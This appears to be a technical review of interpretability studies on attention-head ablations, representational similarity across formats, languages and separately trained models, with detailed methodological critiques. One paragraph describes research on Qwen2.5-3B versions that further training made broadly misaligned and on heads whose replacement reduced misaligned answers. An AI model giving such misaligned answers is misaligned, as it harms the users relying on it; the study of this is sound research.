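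The random control does little to rule this out. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.07% of the variation between words, whereas Ransome chose to delete the dimensions along which the words varied most. Deleting other dimensions that distinguish the words equally well but do not reflect the grid would be a much stronger comparison.

Ransome also combined the two kinds of removal. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the grid directions as well reduced it to 20%. Chance is 18.8%, because words on this grid have three neighbours out of 16 on average. The extra drop suggests that something besides these heads contributes to the deleted directions. Its size is hard to interpret because accuracy was already only about nine points above chance.

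### Two graphs in the same text

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying cannot be the whole explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B texts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, in segments of 100 tokens. In one version, both kinds of walk used the same 16 words. When the text was half grid walks and half ring walks, the plots showed both shapes, in directions at right angles to each other. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that induction circuits would have produced a single blend.

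This argument is weaker than it looks, because adding two patterns together need not destroy either of them. Suppose one walk alternates within the pairs *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, and another within *a*–*c* and *b*–*d*. With equal amounts of both, mixing gives *a* the vector $e_a+\tfrac12e_b+\tfrac12e_c$, and the other words follow the same rule. After centring, the four words lie at the corners of a square:

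| Word | Position along $\tfrac12(e_a+e_b-e_c-e_d)$ | Position along $\tfrac12(e_a-e_b+e_c-e_d)$ |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | ½ | ½ |
| *b* | ½ | −½ |
| *c* | −½ | ½ |
| *d* | −½ | −½ |

One direction groups the words by the first walk's pairs and the other by the second walk's pairs, and the two directions are at right angles. Simple mixing can therefore produce separate structures. Running the same calculation on the actual grid and ring would be an easy way to check whether it does so for them.

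The energy scores in this study also fit poorly with its plots. The ring was only partly visible after 200 tokens and clear after 1,400. A lower energy score means a better match with the graph, yet the score rose from 0.785 to 0.828 (±0.076). The rise may be noise, but it does not support the visual impression that the structure improved.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also tested whether information about the graph affects predictions. They made 200 pairs of texts, one from a grid and one from a ring, that ended in the same word, and copied the final word's vector from one text into the other. Copying after layer 16 moved the model's preference 60% of the way towards the other graph, and copying after layer 30 moved it 99%. The model even favoured connections that had never appeared in the text receiving the vector. But those connections could have appeared in the text the vector came from.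 By layer 30 of 32, induction heads could already have looked up the next word in that text, so the copied vector may simply contain the answer.

A steering experiment is more informative. The researchers subtracted the average final vector on rings from the average on grids, and added five times the difference to the model's vectors on new ring texts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and about zero for a vector from shuffled labels. A single direction therefore has some influence across many texts, which is harder to explain as copying one particular answer. The effect on individual unseen connections was much weaker. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the whole graph in parallel. They did not remove any heads, so they could not test which heads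 produce either one, and they list this as a next step.

### Whether the model can use the grid for anything else

If the model can use the grid as a map, the grid should help with more than the next step of the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation inert in a given context if it plays no causal role in the response, even if researchers can read it from the model's vectors. They measured structure with Dirichlet energy and the correlation between distances in the model and distances on the graph, so their comparisons do not depend on plots.

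The models predicted valid next words well when they could continue the walk immediately. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to predict the next word in a separate reply, although the structure was about equally clear in both. Copying could plausibly explain this difference, because the current token at the start of a reply is a formatting marker rather than the last word of the walk, so an induction head would look up the wrong token.

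Lepori and colleagues then gave the models a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid. Accuracy was only about 40% on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed the words' coordinates explicitly, some models exceeded 75%, so the difficulty of the rule cannot explain all of the errors. The grid structure was also less clear in the examples than in the walk, which suggests the models did not carry it over to the new task.

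These results fit Arditi's view that the grid is a byproduct, but a representation that has no effect in one task may be useful in another. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) made a similar task easier by first showing complete solved examples. Each example had its own walk and put the words in different places, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy improved in nine models, although the grid was no easier to read from their vectors.

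To test whether the models had begun to use the grid, Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear map to recover which words were neighbours, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this 20 times. For comparison, they deleted random directions while keeping the change to each word's vector the same size, a precaution Ransome's experiment lacked. In three Qwen3 models, deleting the grid directions hurt predictions more, relative to this control, when the prompt included solved examples than when it did not. Even with the control, the deleted directions may also have carried other useful information, and the researchers note that part of the improvement came from shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely answers. Still, this is the best evidence so far that models can use the grid, and it suggests that whether they do depends on the prompt. Nobody has yet shown which heads use the grid in these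 cases. A good start would be to repeat Arditi's ablation on prompts with solved examples, where the answer is two steps away from the word in question and copying the next word of the walk is not enough.

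## Formats and languages: cases where performance falls and the shared representation stays

In the word grids, removing one kind of head broke up the shared structure. But in the most careful removal experiment on formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, the model answered worse while its representations in the two formats stayed as similar as before. For languages, two teams have removed heads and measured how much worse the models translate, but neither checked whether sentences with the same meaning in different languages still had similar representations afterwards.

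### Concept heads and function-vector heads

Opiełka and colleagues gave four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models prompts with a few solved examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold", followed by a new word to complete. The prompts covered seven relations, including antonyms, past tenses and causes, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

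They then ranked the heads in two ways. One ranking used a concept score, which measures how closely the similarities between a head's outputs match a table of which prompts show the same relation. The highest-scoring heads are concept heads, whose output depends mostly on the relation and little on the format.

The second ranking used patching. The researchers changed the examples so that they no longer showed a relation ("house → cold, eagle → small"), inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest effects are called function-vector heads. Their summed output, the function vector, can make a model perform the task.

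The two rankings mostly have different heads at the top. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, the top-20 lists had no heads in common, and the top-100 lists shared six. Two random lists of 100 would share about two, so the rankings are not completely unrelated. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance.

The difference also appears when researchers add the vectors to the residual stream. In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Llama-3.1-70B gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. For each prompt format, the table lists the token whose probability rose the most, in percentage points, after the researchers added an "antonym" vector taken from prompts in that format.

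| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", a French word fragment (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector evidently encodes the format as well as the relation. Across all relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects.

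Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept heads do not appear to drive the model's answers in these tasks. When they also patched between formats, for example from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts, none of the top five concept heads was among the five most effective heads in any of the six combinations. But patching one head at a time tests whether that head can restore a task the prompt no longer shows. Concept vectors had little effect without examples in the prompt, but they worked when the prompt contained the relation alongside a competing one. A head that strengthens a relation already in the prompt could therefore matter without ranking among the most effective heads in the patching test.

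### Removing heads that might build the shared representation

Pinier and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers from the previous study, then removed attention heads. Each prompt contained three solved sequences with the same abstract pattern, followed by a fourth missing its last symbol. They computed concept scores as before, but with eight patterns instead of the seven relations.

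The removal targeted repetition heads, which attend mainly to symbols that occur more than once. In Llama-3.1-70B, these heads also tend to have high concept scores. The 130 clearest repetition heads were in layers 16–35 and the top 150 concept heads were in layers 22–39, so the repetition heads could plausibly have supplied the concept heads with the pattern. If so, removing the repetition heads should make the concept heads' outputs less similar across formats.

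To test this, the researchers set the outputs of all 130 repetition heads to zero and recorded the outputs of 73 read-out heads, which were the concept heads in layer 34 or later that were still active. Nearly all of the removed heads were therefore upstream of the read-out heads. Cross-format similarity is the RSA score between a head's outputs on 200 multiple-choice items and its outputs on 200 open-ended items, averaged over the heads.

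They compared the result with two controls. The first was five random sets of heads from similar layers, matched for damage to the model's predictions. The second was 130 novelty heads, which attend mainly to the odd symbol out, from roughly the same layers as the repetition heads.

| Heads removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in cross-format similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | −5.5 | +0.026 |
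| 25 random heads (average of five sets) | −3.8 | −0.017 |
| 130 novelty heads | −15 | −0.060 |

Without the repetition heads, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, while similarity rose from 0.401 to 0.427. This is strong evidence that the concept heads don't depend on these 130 heads for their shared representation, but much weaker evidence that removing those heads improves it. The rise is small and has no confidence interval, and five random sets are too few to show that it is significant. The rise could also come merely from the loss of unrelated variation, which resampling would help to check.

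The damage was not matched exactly. Removing the random sets lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.090 nats, compared with 0.059 for the repetition heads, but reduced accuracy less. This mismatch probably matters little. If the loss of similarity were proportional to the damage in nats, exactly matched random sets would still have lowered similarity, by about 0.011 instead of 0.017.

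The team also trained a classifier to recognise the pattern from the read-out heads of the intact model, then applied it unchanged after each removal. Its accuracy was 100% in every condition, compared with about 12.5% by chance. Since the classifier was not retrained, the information must have stayed in a form it could still use. But identical scores can't show how the conditions differ, and accuracy stayed at 100% even when removing the novelty heads reduced similarity. The classifier used over 9,000 numbers per item, so it could probably have stayed accurate despite considerable damage.

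The RSA similarity score also has a weakness. With 25 items for each of the eight patterns, only 12% of pairs within a format share a pattern, so the score depends largely on how the model arranges different patterns relative to each other. A matched-pair contrast between formats would test more directly whether the model represents the same pattern similarly in both.

The experiment removed only 130 heads, or 2.5% of the model's total. Across the 17 models in the study, an average of 17.5% of heads resembled the repetition type at least moderately, so many similar heads probably remained. Later heads may also have compensated for the loss. The result shows that the removed heads are not necessary for the shared representation, but other repetition heads may still help build it.

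### Heads that resemble brain activity

Pinier and colleagues first found both types of head by looking for heads whose outputs resembled human brain activity. In an earlier experiment, people had solved the same puzzles with icons while researchers recorded their eye movements and EEG. The team averaged the signal from 17 frontal electrodes over the 600 milliseconds after each fixation, and calculated how much it differed between each pair of patterns. A head's brain score is the correlation between these differences and the differences in its outputs for the same pairs.

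A head's brain score barely predicts whether the head helps the model answer. Across the 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rank correlation between brain scores and patching effects averaged 0.017. The correlation with concept scores averaged 0.10, but it was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

The researchers then removed heads in the order of each ranking and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the largest extra drop for each ranking, averaged over the models.

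| Ranking | Largest extra loss (points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Similarity to repetition heads | 11.2 | 15.5% |

Removing the most brain-like heads first hurt performance more than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so these heads contribute, though much less than function-vector heads. Removing heads in order of concept score hurt performance more than random removal in all 17, which weakens the view that concept heads play no part in producing answers. However, 19.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-70B is about 1,000, and a set that large may well include many function-vector heads.

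Depth could explain some of these differences, because the random sets were not matched by layer. Removing 800 novelty heads from anywhere in Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy by 8 points, but removing just 130 from around the same layers as the repetition heads lowered it by 15. That is almost three times the loss from removing the repetition heads themselves. The two types may therefore seem to differ in importance partly because they are in different layers. Pinier and colleagues note that layer-matched controls would help to separate the effect of head type from that of depth.

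In all 17 models, the novelty heads' attention also correlated with where people looked (0.37 on average). The correlation was much stronger for the five patterns in which the odd symbol out is also the correct answer (0.47) than for the other three (0.12). It is therefore unclear whether people and models attended to the symbol because it was unusual or because it was the answer.

These removals do not test whether the brain-like heads produce the model's similarity to the brain. The researchers chose the heads by their similarity to the brain, but measured only accuracy after removing them. To test this, they would need to recompute the brain scores of the heads in later layers after the removal.

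### Removing the heads that translate

Translation requires a model to preserve a sentence's meaning and write it in the right language. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that do each job. They corrupted the example translations given to models in two ways. Replacing the translations with correct ones in various other languages hid the target language, while replacing them with unrelated sentences in the target language hid that the task was translation. Patching then identified the heads that best restored the right output, which were language heads in the first case and translation heads in the second. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for each job overlapped by only about a quarter.

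Setting 1% of the heads to zero had quite different effects depending on the direction of translation:

| Heads removed | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Sharp fall in quality; the model mixes several languages in one sentence | More gradual fall; the output stays in English |
| Translation heads | More gradual fall; the model repeats the source or translates badly | Sharp fall in quality; the output stays in English |

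Lasnier and colleagues suggest that English is the model's default language, so it needs the language heads only to write in other languages. Removing the same number of random heads did much less harm, but the random heads were drawn from the whole model, so depth may again explain part of the difference.

They also measured similarity, but only in the intact model. For each pair of languages, they averaged the output of the top translation head over many prompts. These averages had cosine similarities of about 0.7–0.9 between most translation directions, and close to zero with the head's average output on ordinary web text. The averages for the top language head were generally similar only when the target language was the same, so the shared prompt format alone is unlikely to explain the translation head's high similarity.

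However, averaging over many sentences removes the meaning of each one, so the translation directions probably share a signal to translate, not a representation of what a particular sentence means. Adding the average outputs of 1% of each type of head made the model translate about as well without instructions as it did with them. The translation-head averages could come from a different pair of languages, though this worked less well for Wolof, which the model handles poorly.

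Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, propose that models translate by encoding a sentence as features that are not specific to any one language, and that other tasks use the same features. They used gradient estimates to find heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B that made a correct translation more likely when the model had read the matching source sentence. Many of the same heads ranked highest in all 56 translation directions between eight languages.

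For each target language, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top ten heads with their averages. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads from the same layers. Translation quality, measured by word overlap with a reference translation (BLEU), fell about twice as much as in the control. The models also became worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers on GlobalMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, by more than in the control.

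On a third test, MultiBLiMP, the effect was similar in size to the control's: somewhat larger in Llama-3.1-8B and smaller in Aya-23-8B. This test measures how much more probable a model finds a grammatical sentence than an ungrammatical one. The researchers also removed the ten heads that most reduced the probability of correct translations. The table shows the average change in the grammatical sentence's advantage, in log-probability:

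| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that help translation | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Same-layer control | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Ten that hinder translation | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Same-layer control | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Removing the helpful heads lowered the advantage in all eight languages, and Brinton and colleagues argue that this consistent direction still suggests shared heads. This is weak evidence, because removing the control heads also lowered the advantage in seven of the eight languages in both models. The heads that hinder translation provide better evidence, because removing them raised the advantage in every language, and by much more than the control did.

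The GlobalMMLU result has a different problem, because the replacement values were averages over translation prompts. If those averages contain a signal to translate, as Lasnier and colleagues' results suggest, inserting them into a knowledge question could interfere with answering it. Some of the drop might then come from this interference rather than from losing what the heads normally contribute. Repeating the test with averages from knowledge questions would show how much of the drop comes from the translation signal.

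The same team also found support for the hypothesis without removing any components. Training Llama-3.1-8B on unpaired text, 80% of it in Xhosa, raised its BLEU score for translating Xhosa into English from 16.84 to 24.81. Training on paired translations raised it to 24.88. Much of what the model needs for translation is therefore probably not specific to a pair of languages, but the experiment does not show which components provide it.

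### The missing measurement

The two translation studies show that certain heads matter for translating, but neither shows what happens to cross-language similarity when those heads are removed. Their results are compatible with a model that still represents "The cat is asleep" and its French equivalent alike but fails to write the French sentence, or with one that no longer represents them alike.

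The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could remove the translation heads, give the model sentences and their translations as separate inputs, and compute the matched-pair contrast in a later layer. They could then compare the result with those from removing layer-matched and damage-matched sets of heads. The inputs need to be separate because a translation prompt contains the source sentence, which would make the two sentences' representations harder to compare.

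Removing language heads might even increase the contrast between matching and non-matching descriptions. In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of the same images in ten languages. They subtracted each language's average vector from its representations rather than removing heads. The contrast rose from 0.18 to 0.66 in InternVL3.5-14B and from 0.09 to 0.69 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

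The raw similarity of matching descriptions fell instead, from about 0.83 to 0.66 in InternVL3.5-14B, while that of non-matching descriptions fell from 0.65 to almost zero. Measuring only the similarity of translations would have suggested a loss of convergence, even though the model's representations of matching descriptions had become much easier to tell apart from the rest. An ablation study should therefore subtract each language's average representation both before and after removing heads or layers.

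### Removing parameters instead of heads

Cui and colleagues did measure how languages relate to each other after a removal, but they removed individual parameters and not heads. They first trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese and French, separately for each language. A parameter θ was important for language *L* if it was large and the training repeatedly pushed it to change:

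$$I_L(\theta)=|\theta|\sum_t\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L_L}{\partial\theta^{(t)}}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal L_L$ is the prediction error on text in that language and *t* counts the training steps. The researchers added the three scores and, in each component of every layer, set the 1% of parameters with the highest totals to zero. This changes the output of many heads and feed-forward units without necessarily removing any completely. This test can show that similarity depends on a small share of the parameters, but not which heads produce it.

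After this removal, the models predicted brain activity much less accurately, and the representations of the three languages overlapped in Qwen2.5-7B. The overlap does not show that the model represented the same meaning alike in all three languages. It was inferred from a drop in a score that compares how close words are to others in their own language with how close they are to words in the nearest other language. That score would also fall if the damage had pushed all words together, and Cui and colleagues do describe the representations as compressed. Comparing the model's representations of the three versions of each sentence in *The Little Prince* would distinguish the two possibilities.

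They also removed parameters important for only one language. In Qwen2.5-7B, the languages stayed separate after this removal. In Mistral-8B, predictions of brain activity worsened most for native speakers of that language. Removing English or French parameters affected predictions for both English and French speakers more than for Chinese speakers. These smaller removals are probably more informative than removing the shared parameters, because they left the models largely working. General damage also would not obviously affect one group of speakers more than another.

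Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general damage to the model may explain part of the effect of removing the shared parameters. They recommend varying how many parameters are removed and comparing removals that harm language modelling equally. The effect on brain predictions was weaker for French, but the French scans came from a different type of scanner, so differences between the language groups should be interpreted cautiously.

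### Removing a direction instead of a component

An unchanged similarity score is more convincing if another intervention can lower it. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, provide an example of such an intervention. They took an English sentence's representation *X* in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and averaged the representations of its translations into six other languages to get a vector *T*. They then removed the part of *X* that points in the same direction:

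$$X' = X-\frac{X\cdot T}{\|T\|^2}\,T$$

They did the same to an English paraphrase of the sentence. The similarity between sentences and their paraphrases, measured by shared neighbours, fell sharply. Neither English sentence had contributed to *T*, so at least part of the shared meaning must lie in a direction common to several languages. Removing this direction did not significantly affect the similarity of sentences with the same grammatical structure, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

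The reverse was less clear-cut, because removing the average of sentences with the same grammatical structure did affect similarity of meaning. As a control, Acevedo and colleagues removed the average for a different structure. This usually lowered grammatical similarity less, but it had a surprisingly strong effect in the middle layers when they represented a sentence by its last few tokens joined end to end.

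This method does not show which heads produced the shared direction, because it changes vectors that the model has already computed. It would still be a useful addition to a head-removal study, as a check on whether the similarity score can detect a loss. If subtracting the direction lowers the score but removing the heads does not, the heads are probably not necessary for the similarity.

### Whether shared representations help the model answer

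Evidence from languages suggests that shared representations are useful to the model, although the results on formats might suggest otherwise. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B's representations of the same questions in English and in other languages. The two representations of a question were usually less similar when the model answered correctly only in English than when it answered correctly in both languages. This was the case in 30 of 33 comparisons, though only eight of the differences were statistically significant.

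They then copied the model's internal state from the English version of a question into its run on the other version. Of 148 reading-comprehension questions the model had got wrong in Italian, copying the state at the second-to-last token in layer 14 corrected 68.9%. Some of these corrections could have happened because the English state already contained the letter of the right answer, so the researchers also copied states from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. For 41.2% of the questions, only the state from the matching English question corrected the answer.

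This is good evidence that the model can use information from an English question while processing an Italian one, which would be hard to explain if the two languages had entirely separate representations. It is weaker evidence that poor alignment caused the wrong answers, because the English state may contain the correct answer as well as the meaning of the question. A state from an unrelated question would not supply that answer. Ravisankar and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at one position, so their result does not conflict with the finding that patching individual concept heads has little effect. The shared information may influence answers through many heads and feed-forward blocks together.

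## Testing convergence between separately trained models

In the format and language experiments, a single model produced both representations being compared, so removing a head could change both. When two separately trained models, A and B, are compared, removing a head from A changes only A's representations. Similarity may then fall because the head produced what the models share, or because the damage made A less similar to any intact model.

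### Four comparisons

A small calculation shows how different the explanations can be. Suppose each model represents an input by a single number, *s* + *u* in A and *s* + *w* in B. The models share *s*, while *u* is specific to A and *w* to B. All three parts are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The CKA of A and B, again the squared correlation, is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. The table shows three ways a removal could change A into A′.

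| Effect on A | A′ | CKA of A and A′ | CKA of A′ and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses its specific part | *s* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loses the shared part | *u* | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gains noise with variance 2 | *s* + *u* + noise | 0.5 | 0.125 |

All three removals change A by the same amount, but one doubles its similarity to B, one eliminates it, and one halves it. Similarity can therefore rise simply because the removed head carried content that B lacks. In the last row, similarity halves even though the removal leaves the shared part intact.

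A convincing test needs four comparisons:

1. A with A′, to see how much the removal changed A.
2. A′ with B, to see whether similarity rose or fell from its original level.
3. B with damage-matched versions of A that lack other heads.
4. The same test from B's side, removing the corresponding heads from B and comparing it with the intact A.

The first comparison also limits what the second can show. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle θ between two models' centred tables of inner products, and such angles obey the triangle inequality:

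$$|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{AA'}|\;\le\;\theta_{A'B}\;\le\;\theta_{AB}+\theta_{AA'}$$

If models A and B have a CKA of 0.6, and A has a CKA of 0.95 with A′, the same model after a removal, then the CKA between A′ and B can be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.82. A removal that seems to leave A almost unchanged could therefore nearly halve its similarity to B. If the CKA between A and A′ is 0.99, the range narrows to 0.48–0.71.

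The test from B's side helps show whether the two models share a mechanism or only a result. If similarity depends on a certain type of head in A but not in B, the models may build the same representation in different ways. Removing heads from both models and comparing A′ with B′ can't replace this test, because two damaged models can become more alike when both rely on something simple, such as which words the inputs share.

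Removing the same number of heads from A and B may not damage them equally. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five clearest induction heads from each of several models reduced the benefit they normally get from seeing a random sequence a second time by between 3.6% and 63.7%. It is therefore better to match controls for damage separately in each model.

### Finding the same head in another model

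To test from B's side, researchers need to know which of B's heads correspond to the ones removed from A. They have to match heads by what they do rather than by index, because training from different random starting weights can put the same function in a different head or spread it over several.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well this works. They trained small GPT-style models of 26 designs, repeating most designs 50 times with different random seeds. For each head *h* in model *m*, they recorded the attention weights on 100 prompts. They then searched the same layer of each other model *n* for the head *h′* with the most similar weights, and averaged these best matches over all *N* − 1 other models:

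$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\overline{\cos}\big(A_h^{(m)},A_{h'}^{(n)}\big)$$

The bar means an average over prompts. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in layer 5. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable and the least similar to other heads in their own layer. Letting a head match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

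Even these scores probably overstate the correspondence. The first token can attend only to itself, so part of the attention pattern is the same for every head, and that part makes up more of the pattern in short prompts. Stability did fall sharply when Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. The method also lets two heads in one model match the same head in the other.

Stability also depends on the training method. Heads in the deeper models were more stable with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights small, although the models predicted text about equally well without it. In all designs, the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. The size of this difference means little, because the researchers measured the stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine of their attention weights. It is still plausible that the stream is more stable, since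 different sets of heads can add up to the same total. A middle-layer head in A may therefore have no single counterpart in B, even where the two residual streams agree closely. Sets of heads that behave alike, such as all previous-token heads, are a safer choice for the test from B's side.

Heads are much easier to match between models that share a starting point. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that further training had made broadly misaligned. Separate searches in each version found important heads at some of the same locations. Replacing the contributions of five such heads with those from the original model made misaligned answers rarer than layer-matched replacements did. But all three versions inherited their heads from the same model, so this isn't evidence that separately trained models have matching heads.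 The experiment also measured behaviour rather than representational similarity.

### Similarity and removal in *Convergence Without Understanding*

*Convergence Without Understanding* studies both similarity between models and the effects of removal. It tests 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The main scores are averages over all 91 pairs of 14 models. The other two models, which are the largest, served as a check.

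The researchers split each model at a "decision layer", the first layer where a simple classifier, or probe, could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently.

There are several reasons to doubt this reading. If the model is better at some types of problem than others, a probe can beat chance just by recognising the type, so the split need not mark a decision. The last layers also prepare scores for the next token, which models with different vocabularies must do differently. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a LessWrong post about models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, suggests a similar explanation for a sharp drop in CKA over the last few layers. *Convergence Without Understanding*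 also gives a CKA of 0.917 for "deep" layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision.

The scores are also raw CKA, uncorrected for chance. By the approximation for random data, unrelated vectors with 1,536 dimensions, the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B, would score about 0.66 on 800 inputs, though chance levels for real representations are usually lower. Still, the LessWrong post used debiased CKA and found averages of only 0.05–0.1 between model families, with maxima around 0.2. Its inputs and read-out points were different, but its scores are low enough that 0.875 should not count as near-perfect agreement.

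The paper then describes two kinds of removal. For the first, the researchers trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was 66% accurate there, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers then deleted the directions that the probes used and counted how many answers changed.

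On problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed. There were only five such problems, so this would be about one answer in 70 if all 14 models took part. On problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5% of answers changed, ranging from 3% to 7% across eight models.

We would expect a low rate even if models relied heavily on their shared representations, although the paper takes it as a sign that they barely use them. The probe beat simple guessing by only about three percentage points, so the deleted directions carried little information about whether a model was likely to get a problem right, and a model doesn't need that information to solve the problem. Deleting the directions that distinguish one problem's content from another's would be a much stronger test of whether models use the representations they share.

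For the second kind of removal, the researchers set single heads to zero at three depths in six models, using 30 problems that each model had answered correctly. For each model, the table lists the attention design reported in the paper and the largest share of answers that changed when any one head was removed.

| Model | Design according to the paper | Largest share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
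| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Separate keys and values | 63.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Separate | 46.7% |
| Gemma-1-2B | Separate | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Separate | 43.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Shared | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Shared | 20.0% |

The paper suggests that models with separate keys and values for each head distribute their computation differently from models whose heads share them. But the model at the top of the table belongs in the shared group. Its configuration file on Hugging Face lists 12 attention heads and only two sets of keys and values, and ModuleLLM Tutorial's *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct* gives the same numbers. With this correction, models with shared keys and values range from 20% to 63%, so little of the contrast between the groups remains. Each figure is also the maximum over many heads on just 30 problems, so chance inflates it.

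The researchers measured the models' answers after both removals but did not recompute CKA, so the results do not show which heads the similarity between models depends on.

Another of the paper's findings would be a good starting point for such a test. Models were more alike on problems that at most four of the 14 solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. The proposed explanation is that heads spread their attention more widely on hard problems, so their outputs approach a plain average that any model would compute. The evidence for this is a correlation in six models. If the explanation is right, removing the heads with the most widely spread attention should lower CKA on hard problems more than removing other heads from the same layers.

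### Why untrained models can look more alike than trained ones

The same paper reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435. The paper attributes much of the similarity between models to their common architecture and concludes that training makes them less similar.

The inputs themselves offer a simpler explanation for the high untrained scores. An untrained attention layer does little more than average random vectors, one for each token in the text. Let $p_{it}$ be the share of token *t* in text *i*, and suppose the random vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other, as random vectors with many dimensions are. The inner product of two averages is then

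$$x_i\cdot x_j\;\approx\;\sum_t p_{it}\,p_{jt}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the words in the two texts, not on the model's weights. Two untrained models that tokenize text similarly will therefore produce similar tables of inner products, which CKA compares. Using four collections of problems, each with its own style, strengthens this effect. Computing CKA between each trained model and a table of word counts would show how much of the similarity comes from the words alone.

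In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found an even larger reversal between Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, an older Google model. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.81–0.82 without training and 0.013–0.015 with it. Neighbour overlap rose with training, from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the trained models' low CKA to a few dimensions with very large values.

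The high CKA between untrained models may be due to chance, because the inputs were only 24 pairs of words, and random data with 48 inputs and 768 dimensions would score about 0.94. Shared words, but not chance, can explain the neighbour overlap of 0.592 between untrained models in *Convergence Without Understanding*. Large values may also have lowered the overlap between that paper's trained models. Neither study is good evidence that training makes models less alike.

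*Convergence Without Understanding* also reports a CKA of exactly 0.000 at the embedding layer, before any attention, and attributes it to the models' different vocabularies. A likelier cause is that similarity was measured at the last token of the prompt. At this layer, a vector depends only on its own token. If every prompt ended in the same token, such as a marker that opens the model's reply, each model would produce 800 identical vectors. CKA subtracts their mean, which would leave only zeros and make the result 0/0, which code often returns as 0. Different vocabularies should not produce an exact zero, because raw CKA between unrelated vectors is normally positive.

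If the embedding vectors do not vary at all, the rise in similarity from 0 to 0.944 in the middle layers is not evidence that learning created the similarity, because the first attention layer would bring in information from the rest of the prompt even in an untrained model. Checking whether the vectors vary would settle this question.

### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have removed heads from one trained model and then remeasured its similarity to a separately trained model. Studdiford and Lupyan used much the same design with people in place of the second model, but they compared answers rather than representations.

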